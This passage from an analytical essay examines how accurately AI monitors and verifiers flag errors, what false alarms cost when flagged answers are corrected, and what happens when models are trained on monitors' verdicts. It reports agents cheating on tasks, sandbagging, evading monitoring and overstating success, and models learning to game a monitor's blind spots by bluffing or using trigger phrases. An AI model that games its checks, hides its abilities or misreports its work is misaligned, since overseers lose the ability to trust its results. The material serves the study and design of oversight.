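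These results show that models do not predict the researchers' preferences well. They do not establish that the models have worse judgement, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model that predicted success better than the researchers would still lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The comparison may also favour people, since Baig and colleagues kept the kinds of pairs on which people tend to agree.

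Where researchers can carry out the work and measure the results, they can compare a monitor's judgements with what happened. But if even experts can't confirm an error, only a test like TASTE is possible, and it measures whether the monitor agrees with experts rather than whether it is correct.

### Is a monitor better or only more lenient?

Even with good labels, a single rate can mislead. Among the eight monitors in the physics study, DeepSeek's V4 Flash had the highest recall without access to the answers, at 97%. But it also flagged 92% of the correct solutions, so its flags barely distinguished wrong solutions from correct ones.

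A monitor's error rates depend on its *discrimination*, meaning how well it tells wrong work from correct work, and on its *threshold*, meaning how suspicious something must look before the monitor flags it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures them separately:

$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

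The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A higher $d'$ means the monitor is better at telling errors from non-errors. A higher $c$ means it flags items less readily. The table gives an invented example with a base error rate of 10%.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 15.9% | 37% | 2.0 | 0 |
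| More lenient | 69.1% | 6.7% | 53% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Better | 84.1% | 6.7% | 58% | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The more lenient monitor is no better than the original at telling wrong work from correct work. It has far fewer false alarms and much higher precision, but it misses almost twice as many errors. Someone who examined only its flags would conclude that it had improved.

This can happen by accident. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so every flag was a false alarm. Before some of the checks, they showed the model a completed exchange in which it had checked a different solution and then been asked to repair it. For comparison, they used an equally long exchange about an unrelated task.

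The earlier repair exchange reduced false alarms for all three models and all five wordings of the instructions, by between 2.8 and 11.5 percentage points. To find out why, the researchers also tested the models on solutions that contained errors. The models had become more reluctant to flag anything, but their ability to tell flawed solutions from correct ones had not detectably improved. A small improvement could have gone unnoticed, because the test for this ability was only half as sensitive as the test for reluctance to flag.

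Leniency can still be useful. One of the three models had been flagging 69% of the correct solutions, and the researchers examined 50 false alarms by hand and judged 82% to be simply wrong. Whether it is worth missing more errors to avoid such flags depends on the costs in OpenAI's formula. Developers should know when they are making this trade, which they might do unintentionally if they let one model check and repair many items in a single conversation.

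Telling OpenAI's code reviewer to report only the most critical problems, or as many as possible, moves its threshold. Giving GPT-5 access to the repository improved its discrimination, so it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

### False alarms on honest failures

A monitor that looks for cheating by AI agents must tell cheating apart from ordinary mistakes. Either can make an agent's visible score higher than its real progress. If the monitor flags an honest mistake as cheating, that is a false alarm, even though the agent's work is wrong.

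In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent matched orders with delivery records. The visible score was the share of orders the agent marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. An honest agent could reach the same score by mistakenly entering wrong quantities. Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying the agent's actions, so the labels did not depend on a judge's opinion.

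A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of 14 cheating attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With a different prompt, it flagged none of the honest failures but caught only 4 of the attempts, so the new prompt mostly raised its threshold for flagging. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. This suggests it is better at telling cheating from honest failure, though 14 attempts are too few for a precise estimate.

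Kezendirane then tested a form of cheating that the prompts had not mentioned, in which the agent added easy, irrelevant orders to its list and completed them to raise the score. Gemini usually described this accurately but never flagged it, even when its instructions defined cheating as anything that raises the score without real progress. In a follow-up test, the small monitor was given the full record of the agent's actions and flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described actions that had not occurred. Someone who graded only the verdicts would have concluded that the small monitor understood the new form of cheating and that Gemini had not noticed it.

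Tests also need to include agents that have done nothing wrong. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first trained monitors by rewarding concerning findings or the correct naming of a hidden behaviour in the model under investigation. The monitors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include models with no hidden behaviour to keep false alarms low.

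### Checking agents' logs at scale

False alarms become a practical problem when there are too many logs for people to read. In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI models to analyse the evidence. METR warned that these models may have made errors it had not caught. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

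Hall and Thompson tested several models as monitors on an earlier set of agent logs that METR's reviewers had labelled by hand. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities. The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its written reasoning, so the sandbagging result may not carry over to models that sandbag on their own.

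OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 98% recall for GPT-5 on reward hacking in this study, and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%.

Precision falls further when misbehaviour is rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. If reward hacking also occurred in 2% of sessions, a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 1,960 of every 100,000 sessions and falsely flag 4,900, so its precision would be about 29%.

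Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This is possible because false alarms can be subtracted from a total even when nobody knows which flags are false. If $f$ is the share of logs that the monitor flags, then

$$\text{share of logs with misbehaviour} = \frac{f - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

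In the example above, the monitor flags 6.86% of the sessions, and the formula correctly gives 2% as the share that contained misbehaviour. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Assuming a rate of 4% instead of the correct 5% would raise the estimate to 3%, and assuming 6% would lower it to 0.9%.

A false-alarm rate measured for one monitor model or set of logs may be far off for another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as detectors of reward hacking, using the same threshold on their suspicion scores, and found false-alarm rates from 2.2% to 35.3%. For the four strongest models with complete results, recall was about 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long agent logs than on the other material. The collections differ in many ways, so length may not be the cause. Anyone using a monitor to estimate how often a system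 misbehaves therefore needs to check a random sample of that system's logs by hand, including some that the monitor did not flag.

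## When correcting flagged answers makes a system less reliable

Many systems send every flagged answer back to a model for correction and use the result without human review, so a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A human reviewer who recognised the false alarm would lose time checking it but could leave the answer unchanged.

The *repair rate* is the share of flagged wrong answers that become right after correction. The *damage rate* is the share of flagged right answers that become wrong. *Net regress* occurs when checking and correcting leave a system with more errors than before.

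### The net change in errors

A wrong answer becomes right only if the monitor flags it and the correction succeeds. A right answer becomes wrong only if the monitor flags it by mistake and the correction breaks it. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{base error rate} \times \text{recall} \times \text{repair rate}$$

$$\text{harm} = (1 - \text{base error rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate} \times \text{damage rate}$$

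After correction, the error rate is the base error rate minus the gain plus the harm. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive this formula for a system that corrects chemistry answers. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use it for models that revise their own answers.

Suppose a monitor has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the corrections have an 80% repair rate and a 50% damage rate. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers from each of two models.

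| | Model wrong 20% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 1,280 | 128 |
| Right answers flagged | 400 | 490 |
| Right answers broken | 200 | 245 |
| Wrong answers at the end | 920 | 317 |

The weaker model's error rate falls from 20% to 9.2%, while the stronger model's rises from 2% to about 3.2%. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases. The stronger model simply has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to break. The gain and the harm are equal when

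$$\text{base error rate} = \frac{\text{false-alarm rate} \times \text{damage rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{repair rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times \text{damage rate}} = \frac{0.025}{0.64 + 0.025} \approx 3.8\%.$$

A useful monitor can therefore become harmful as the model it checks improves, and the company using it might not notice. If the company replaced the weaker model with the stronger one, its final error rate would fall from 9.2% to 3.2%, and the upgrade would look like a success. Only a comparison with the uncorrected answers would show that the new model does better without the monitor. For the monitor to stop adding errors at a base error rate of 2%, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 2.6%, or the damage rate of the corrections below about 26%.

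Repeating the process does not help the stronger model. If the rates stayed the same in every round, the weaker model's error rate would fall from 20% to 9.2%, then 5.6%, then 4.4%, and the stronger model's would rise from 2% to 3.2%, then 3.6%. Both would approach the break-even rate of 3.8%. Later rounds would probably fix a smaller share of errors, because the remaining errors are the ones the monitor missed or the corrections failed to fix.

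The rates may also change as models improve. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to recheck their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 had solved 66% of the problems and repaired 26.8% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku had solved 70% and repaired 29.1%, and a DeepSeek model had solved 94% and repaired 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and the rest came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it.

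The evidence is thin, since DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, and each model classified its own errors. Li also tested only wrong answers, so the study did not measure damage rates. But if better models do make errors that are harder to repair, monitors will become harmful sooner. In the example above, halving the repair rate to 40% would raise the break-even base error rate from 3.8% to about 7.2%.

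### How precise the flags have to be

A developer who does not know the base error rate can still work out whether corrections help by looking only at the flagged answers. If $N$ is the number of flags, $p$ their precision, $R$ the repair rate and $D$ the damage rate, then the number of right answers changes by

$$N\,[\,pR - (1 - p)D\,],$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{D}{R + D}.$$

This threshold is the break-even precision. It depends only on the ratio of the damage rate to the repair rate, and it is 50% when the two are equal. In the example above, it is 0.5/1.3, or about 38%. The monitor's precision is 80% on the weaker model and 25% on the stronger one, so the corrections help the weaker model and harm the stronger one. Recall does not affect whether corrections help, because a missed error leaves the system no worse than it was.

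*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) applied this test to 1,319 school mathematics questions. The monitored model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which answered 27.8% of them correctly at the first attempt. A detector checked each solution for signs of error, such as false equations and unused numbers, and flagged 540 solutions. Of these, 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. The model then tried the flagged questions again, and its new answers replaced the old ones.

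The retries repaired 58 of the 473 wrong answers and broke 50 of the 67 right ones. The repair rate was therefore 12.3% and the damage rate 74.6%, so the break-even precision was

$$\frac{0.746}{0.123 + 0.746} \approx 85.9\%.$$

The detector was right on seven of every eight flags, which put it barely above the threshold. Correct answers rose from 367 to 375, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66 answers, assuming the repair rate stayed the same.

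Repairs were rare because most of the model's errors could not be fixed by correcting a single step. In two thirds of the wrong solutions, the arithmetic in every equation was correct. In one question, for example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model had to work out how much she earns. It began by multiplying 16 by 3, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly. Because the first step was wrong, a retry meant starting over on a question the model had just failed.

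Hegde also tried keeping both answers and choosing between them. To test a solution, a program changed one number in the question and used the solution's method to calculate the new answer. If the model's answer to the changed question matched the program's, that counted in the solution's favour. This raised the gain from 8 answers to 15, which could still be due to chance.

Theron (2026) found in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* that a much less precise monitor could be useful. Four small open models solved mathematics problems in steps and rated their confidence after each step. Theron cut off solutions just after the first wrong step, inserted a confidence rating of either 10%, which served as a flag, or 95%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same with error-free solutions to measure the harm a false alarm would do.

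The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B, when its instructions told it to recheck its work if its rating fell below 50%. A low rating instead of a high one raised the share of flawed solutions that ended with the right answer from 23.0% to 38.0%, but lowered the share for sound solutions from 89.8% to 84.0%. Dividing the loss of about 6 points by the combined gain and loss of about 21 points gives a break-even precision of about 28%, so a monitor could still help even if just over 70% of its flags were wrong.

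The main difference from Hegde's system is the effect of a false alarm. Hegde's system threw away the right answer, and the weak model usually failed to find it again. Theron's flag marked the existing steps as doubtful but left them in place, and Qwen usually reached the right answer anyway. The break-even precision also differed between models given the same instructions. It was 58.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 81.4% for Mistral 7B, which repaired few errors and lost many right answers.

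These thresholds are calculated, since Theron did not test a monitor. They assume that the flag arrives exactly at the first wrong step, and the benefit is calculated relative to an inserted rating of 95%. When Qwen kept its own rating, 26.2% of the flawed solutions ended correctly, so the benefit over leaving the model alone was closer to 12 points than 15. If the damage is the same, the threshold is about 33%.

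A monitor that checks every step also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, a solution with five correct steps has a 77% chance ($0.95^5$) of avoiding a false alarm. Theron treats the other 23% of solutions as lost, but this seems too pessimistic for a model like Qwen, which recovered from most false alarms.

### A chemistry system that looks up the answer

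The system of Polat and colleagues shows how much depends on the information that comes with a flag. Its verifier is a fixed program, so it is not a monitor, but corrections based on its flags follow the same formula. The system works as follows:

1. The program extracts specific claims from a model's answer, such as a compound's molecular formula.
2. It compares them with physical laws and with databases such as PubChem, a public collection of chemical data.
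3. If a claim disagrees with the database, the program gives the model the database's value and asks it to answer again.
4. If no check fails, the answer stays as it is.

The researchers tested this on 528 questions and four models. Among answers that gave a molecular formula, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%. The program flagged 82% of the wrong formulas, and the model corrected 97% of those. With these figures, and ignoring any damage, the formula for the final error rate predicts 4.5%. The system also made less than a third as many database lookups as one that retrieved reference data for every question.

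Almost all of the gain came from the models with the most errors. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1%, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell from 20% to 2%. The drops for Claude Sonnet 5, from 10% to 8%, and GPT-5.5, from 1% to zero, could be due to chance. The 4% figure also leaves out answers in which the program could not find a formula. If those count as failures, 25% of the answers still failed after correction. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers tested separately, gave wrong formulas half the time. Correction did not help because the model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the program could not read.

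The system helped much less with formation energies (the energy that a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements). The error rate fell only from 31% to 24%, because the program caught 19% of the errors. The researchers then added a second detector, which flagged a value when the model gave different values in repeated attempts. This raised the share of errors caught to about 95% where the program could read the values, but the error rate did not fall. The new detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. It also could not supply a reference value, and only 46% of the answers it sent back ended up correct.

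When the models critiqued their own answers without a database, their answers for formation energies became less accurate. They changed 55 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35 wrong ones, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%. For molecular formulas and crystal structures, self-critique changed the error rate by at most one percentage point. Self-critique cannot supply a formation energy that a model never learned, but it can lead the model to replace a value it had recalled correctly.

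A database can also be the wrong standard. The program flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values. The database's values came from a standard calculation method that underestimates band gaps, so they differed from the measurements. When the researchers accepted either kind of value, the error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero.

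At most 9 of the 116 flags marked real errors, so precision was no higher than 8%. Models nearly always accepted the values this system gave them, so correcting the band gaps would have replaced many sound measurements with poorer estimates. Anyone grading the results against the same database would have counted each replacement as a corrected error.

When all of a model's answers are already correct, correction can only make them worse. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gave correct values for all 35 physical constants before correction, but their accuracy afterwards was 97.1% and 94.3%. These drops are small enough to be due to chance, but Polat and colleagues traced all the harm to false flags on correct values. One reference value followed an outdated convention, and after the researchers corrected it, the system no longer made any of the two models' correct answers wrong. On the half-lives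 of 63 isotopes, where the models made more errors, the same method raised accuracy from 81% to 91%.

Even an accurate correction may not improve the final answer. The researchers wrote 52 tasks that depend on a checkable fact, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula. When the program checked only the facts, accuracy fell from 83% to 80%, though the drop may be due to chance. The corrections fixed 28% of the final answers that were wrong because of a factual error, but introduced errors into 8% of the correct ones. In an audit of 205 flags, 203 were irrelevant to the final answer. When the program also calculated the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

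### Do models improve their own answers?

The self-critique in the chemistry study is an example of *self-correction*, in which a model reviews and revises its own work without outside information. Studies of whether this helps have had conflicting results.

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on college-level materials science questions. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered each question, looked for problems in their answer, and revised it. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, lowering accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had changed a correct solution to fix a fault that didn't exist. Excessive rounding or precision caused another 8.7%.

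In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the opposite overall. When they pooled the results of five models, self-correction improved performance on every test. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Like Sudoku, these puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. Self-correction removed an average of about two thirds of the errors on them, and no model turned a right answer into a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

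The table compares the two studies using their published counts. Because the models reviewed every answer, the share repaired is out of all wrong answers, and the share broken is out of all right answers. The break-even column gives the base error rate above which self-correction would help. The materials science figures are approximate because they use the models' accuracy from a separate run without self-correction.

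| Test | Model | Wrong at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Break-even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Mistral Large | 65% | 50% | 6% | 11% | +30 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 87% | 17% | 63% | 78% | +6.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 16% | 27% | 63% | +1.2 |
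| Materials science | Five models | 33% | 14% | 10% | 42% | −2.1 |

On the materials science questions, the models were somewhat more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one to a wrong one. They still lost accuracy because they had about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 showed much worse judgement on Humanity's Last Exam, where it abandoned 63% of its right answers, but it gained 6.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. An overall gain therefore does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

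The base error rate also explains why accuracy fell most on easy questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones.

Self-correction also tends to help more on tasks that are easier to verify, according to Stav and colleagues, who had two models rate about 23 kinds of reasoning task for ease of verification. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns, whether or not anything was wrong with the first one, and scored worse.

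*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports overall gains, mostly with older models and about 100 questions per test. The largest average gain was 12.7 points, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models that already reasoned at length gained little. Methods that consulted outside sources were steadier than self-review, which is consistent with the chemistry results.

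However, their published averages leave out the worst method, a version of a technique called Reflexion without its usual tools, which lowered accuracy on five of the six tests where they tried it. Including it reduces the average gain on competition mathematics from 5.0 points to 2.9. The baseline on GPQA was only 19%, below what guessing would average on the usual four-option version, so some first answers may have failed for reasons unrelated to science.

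One such reason is that the grading program could not read the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model runs out of space before stating its answer, the program marks it wrong. If a revision then states that same answer, the revision looks like a correction. If the first answer was right and the revision is cut off, the revision appears to have made it wrong. Changing the prompts turned an apparent harm into an apparent gain with the same models and tasks.

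Counting only the answers that were readable both before and after revision removed most of the effect. Two large models showed apparent gains of up to 27.5 points, but no net change among the readable answers in any of five tests. The smallest models did change their answers, often for the worse. Polat and colleagues similarly found that nearly all of an apparent rise in accuracy on physical constants, from 84% to 99%, came from a fault in how their program read numbers. Formatting may therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies of self-correction.

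### How the correction is made

A developer can change the repair and damage rates without changing the monitor, for example by changing how confidently the criticism is worded. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models answered questions with complete evidence in front of them, with or without a false claim about the answer. When the claim was confidently worded and presented as coming from an assistant, Nvidia's Nemotron lost 102 right answers and gained 18, a net loss of 16.1 percentage points. When an insistent user made the claim, the net loss was 32.9 points. A monitor that describes a nonexistent fault with great certainty could do similar damage, even to a model that has the evidence to reject the criticism.

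Models also need room to work out whether a criticism is right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested how models respond when someone challenges their answers. When replies were limited to 96 tokens (about 70 words), a pattern in the models' internal activity separated the wrong answers they corrected from the wrong answers they kept. The same pattern helped predict which right answers they would abandon. This suggests that a model with little room to reason relies partly on a general willingness to change its answer, which would raise the repair and damage rates together. The paper concludes that the length of the reply determines whether a challenge leads a model to give in or to correct itself.

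Correcting several attempts and taking a vote can limit the damage from any one bad correction. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, put each through four rounds of critique and correction, and used the most common final answer. They found that individual corrections were unreliable, but a correction that makes one solution wrong affects the result only if it changes which answer is most common.

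On one set of problems, a very small model scored 29.4% with a plain vote among eight solutions and 58.0% when it corrected them before voting. A larger model trained for mathematics improved from 79.0% to 81.6%. But correction required 104 model outputs per problem instead of eight, and the researchers did not test whether a plain vote among 104 solutions would have done as well.

### What the formula leaves out

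The formula counts every error equally. In the first example, the corrections repaired 128 of the stronger model's answers and broke 245, but they would still be worthwhile if the average repaired error did more than 1.9 times as much harm as the average new one. This could be true of a monitor that mostly catches security holes and sometimes makes working code clumsier. Conversely, the weaker model's 1,280 repairs would not be worth 200 new errors if the repairs fixed trivial slips and the average new error did more than 6.4 times as much harm.

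The harm from losing a right answer also depends on what replaces it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, an insistent user's false claim led OpenAI's gpt-oss to lose 67 of 468 right answers. The model declined to answer in 34 of those cases and adopted the false claim in 19. The formula counts both as damage, but a user who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

Corrections also take time, and even unflagged answers have to wait for the monitor. With the rates in the first example, a system checks about nine answers for each error it removes if the model is wrong 20% of the time, and about 121 if the model is wrong 5% of the time. At ten seconds per check, 121 checks take about 20 minutes. The method of Bilal and colleagues needs 13 successive rounds of writing before it can take a vote, a delay that may be acceptable for a mathematics problem but not for a live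 conversation.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody changes their behaviour because of the monitor. OpenAI has seen signs that teams rely too heavily on clean reviews from its code reviewer. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and its users catch a fifth of the errors themselves, leaving 4%. Adding the monitor from the first example would reduce the model's error rate from 5% to about 4.2%, so it is an improvement by the formula. But if the users then stopped checking, they would be left with an error rate of about 4.2% instead of 4%.

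## Training a model on a monitor's verdicts

Developers can use a monitor's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its proof checker. The model then becomes more likely to write whatever the monitor approves, including wrong answers that the monitor fails to flag. When a monitor only checks individual answers, the model that wrote them doesn't change. If OpenAI's code reviewer misses a bug in one pull request, for example, the next pull request is no more likely to contain it.

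Training a model on a monitor's verdicts changes which of the monitor's mistakes do the most harm. In a system that corrects flagged answers, the harm comes from false alarms, which can lead to a right answer being changed to a wrong one, while a miss just leaves a wrong answer in place. In training, a miss rewards the model for a wrong answer, so the model may produce more answers like it. A false alarm withholds the reward for a right answer, which usually only slows learning.

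### How a rare miss becomes common

Suppose a model works carefully on 99% of difficult questions and gets half of those right. On the other 1%, it bluffs by citing an impressive theorem that does not apply. The monitor always approves the bluffs but judges every careful answer correctly, so its recall is 98%.

Suppose also that each round of training scales the frequency of each style of answer in proportion to how often the monitor approves it, and that the careful answers do not improve. The monitor approves all the bluffs and half of the careful answers, so the ratio of bluffs to careful answers doubles every round, from 1:99 to 2:99, then 4:99.

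| Round of training | Bluffs | Right answers | Answers the monitor approves | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 98% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 61% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 21.8% | 78.2% | 28% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 5% |

The monitor is the same in every row, but its recall falls because a growing share of the model's errors are of the one kind the monitor misses. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think training was going very well.

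Real training also improves the careful answers, which reduces the advantage of bluffing. If careful answers were right 90% of the time, the ratio would grow by only 11% a round. The outcome depends partly on whether the model learns to solve the problems before it learns to bluff.

### Random and systematic errors

In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

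A monitor's error is *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the question or the answer. A right answer then wins approval with probability 1 − false-alarm rate, and a wrong one with probability 1 − recall. The difference is

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

In theory, the model learns more slowly as $J$ shrinks, learns nothing when $J$ is zero, and learns to be wrong when $J$ is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, so $J$ was only 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts, which the theory does not predict.

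A *systematic* error depends on a feature of the question or the answer, such as a word or a format that the model can learn to use or avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program graded the answers, and the researchers added errors of their choice to its verdicts. They could still measure the models' true accuracy, which began at roughly 20%. The table shows the true accuracy after training.

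| Errors added to the verdicts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approve half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approve answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approve any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
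| Approve any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false alarms mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the checking program rejected every answer in English, including nearly all of the correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

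Systematic misses did lasting damage. When "Certainly" guaranteed approval, the models opened with that word and then worked through the problem mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer won approval, right answers no longer scored higher than wrong ones, and the models stopped improving. When "python" guaranteed approval, the models wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output. This habit interfered with solving the problem, so accuracy collapsed. For the sum above, one of these answers was about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

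### Why accuracy at the start does not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues also changed the program to approve near misses in only one direction, either slightly too high or slightly too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it approved, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model's answers fall within 5 of the number it aims for. If a monitor approves anything from 90 to 110, aiming for 100 always wins approval. If it approves only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 wins approval about half the time and aiming for 105 always does. The second monitor makes fewer mistakes, but it teaches the model to overestimate.

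The effect of rewarding a phrase also depended on what the model did when it used the phrase. At the start, OLMo wrote "to the result" in 12.1% of its answers, and those answers were better than its others. When this phrase guaranteed approval, the model's accuracy levelled off at 68%. OLMo also started out writing "reason step by" in 12.8% of its answers, which were worse than its others. When that phrase guaranteed approval, the model repeated its instructions over and over and got 2% right.

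Some of the monitor's systematic misses did no harm because the model never learned to exploit them. OLMo wrote "Let me verify" in 5.9% of its answers, and those answers tended to be worse than average. When the monitor approved every answer containing the phrase, the phrase still disappeared, and accuracy reached 89%. A version of Qwen that already followed instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the monitor's error on that word had no effect. A monitor that is safe for training one model can therefore ruin another.

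These errors were artificial and the task was simple, though a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Language models used as monitors can fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved stock opening phrases. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

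### The evidence that an imperfect monitor is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and scored it mainly by the share of tests its programs passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for all the model's answers to a question.

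With correct results, the model scored 0.890. Reversing the results in up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. The researchers caution that the true losses could be larger. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model also lost marks for leaving out a code block, and the researchers never reversed that penalty, so the penalty always gave the model some correct guidance.

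Reversing the results for a whole group of answers reverses every comparison within that group. If this happens with probability $p$, the average training signal is $1 - 2p$ times its normal strength, so at 30% it is still 40% as strong and points in the right direction. Reversing the results for individual answers seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing whole groups and 0.900 for correct results, but the researchers ran this test only twice.

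The researchers made a new choice each time about which groups to reverse, so the model could not learn to cause an error. They state that these experiments do not model a monitor's persistent blind spots. Random errors did limited damage both here and in the other study's arithmetic experiments.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with models that predicted whether each program would pass them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges approved over 90% of correct programs, so false alarms were not the main problem, but the smaller judge's approvals were less often right. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers did not establish what the model had exploited. Still, approval would rise while performance fell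 if the judge systematically missed some errors.

Some errors are systematic, but the model cannot exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. This is worse than the effect of random error at low rates, but accuracy did not collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

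### Reducing the damage

If developers know a monitor's error rates, they can correct the reward. Let $v$ be 1 when the monitor approves an answer and 0 when it does not, $m$ the share of wrong answers it misses, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The corrected reward is

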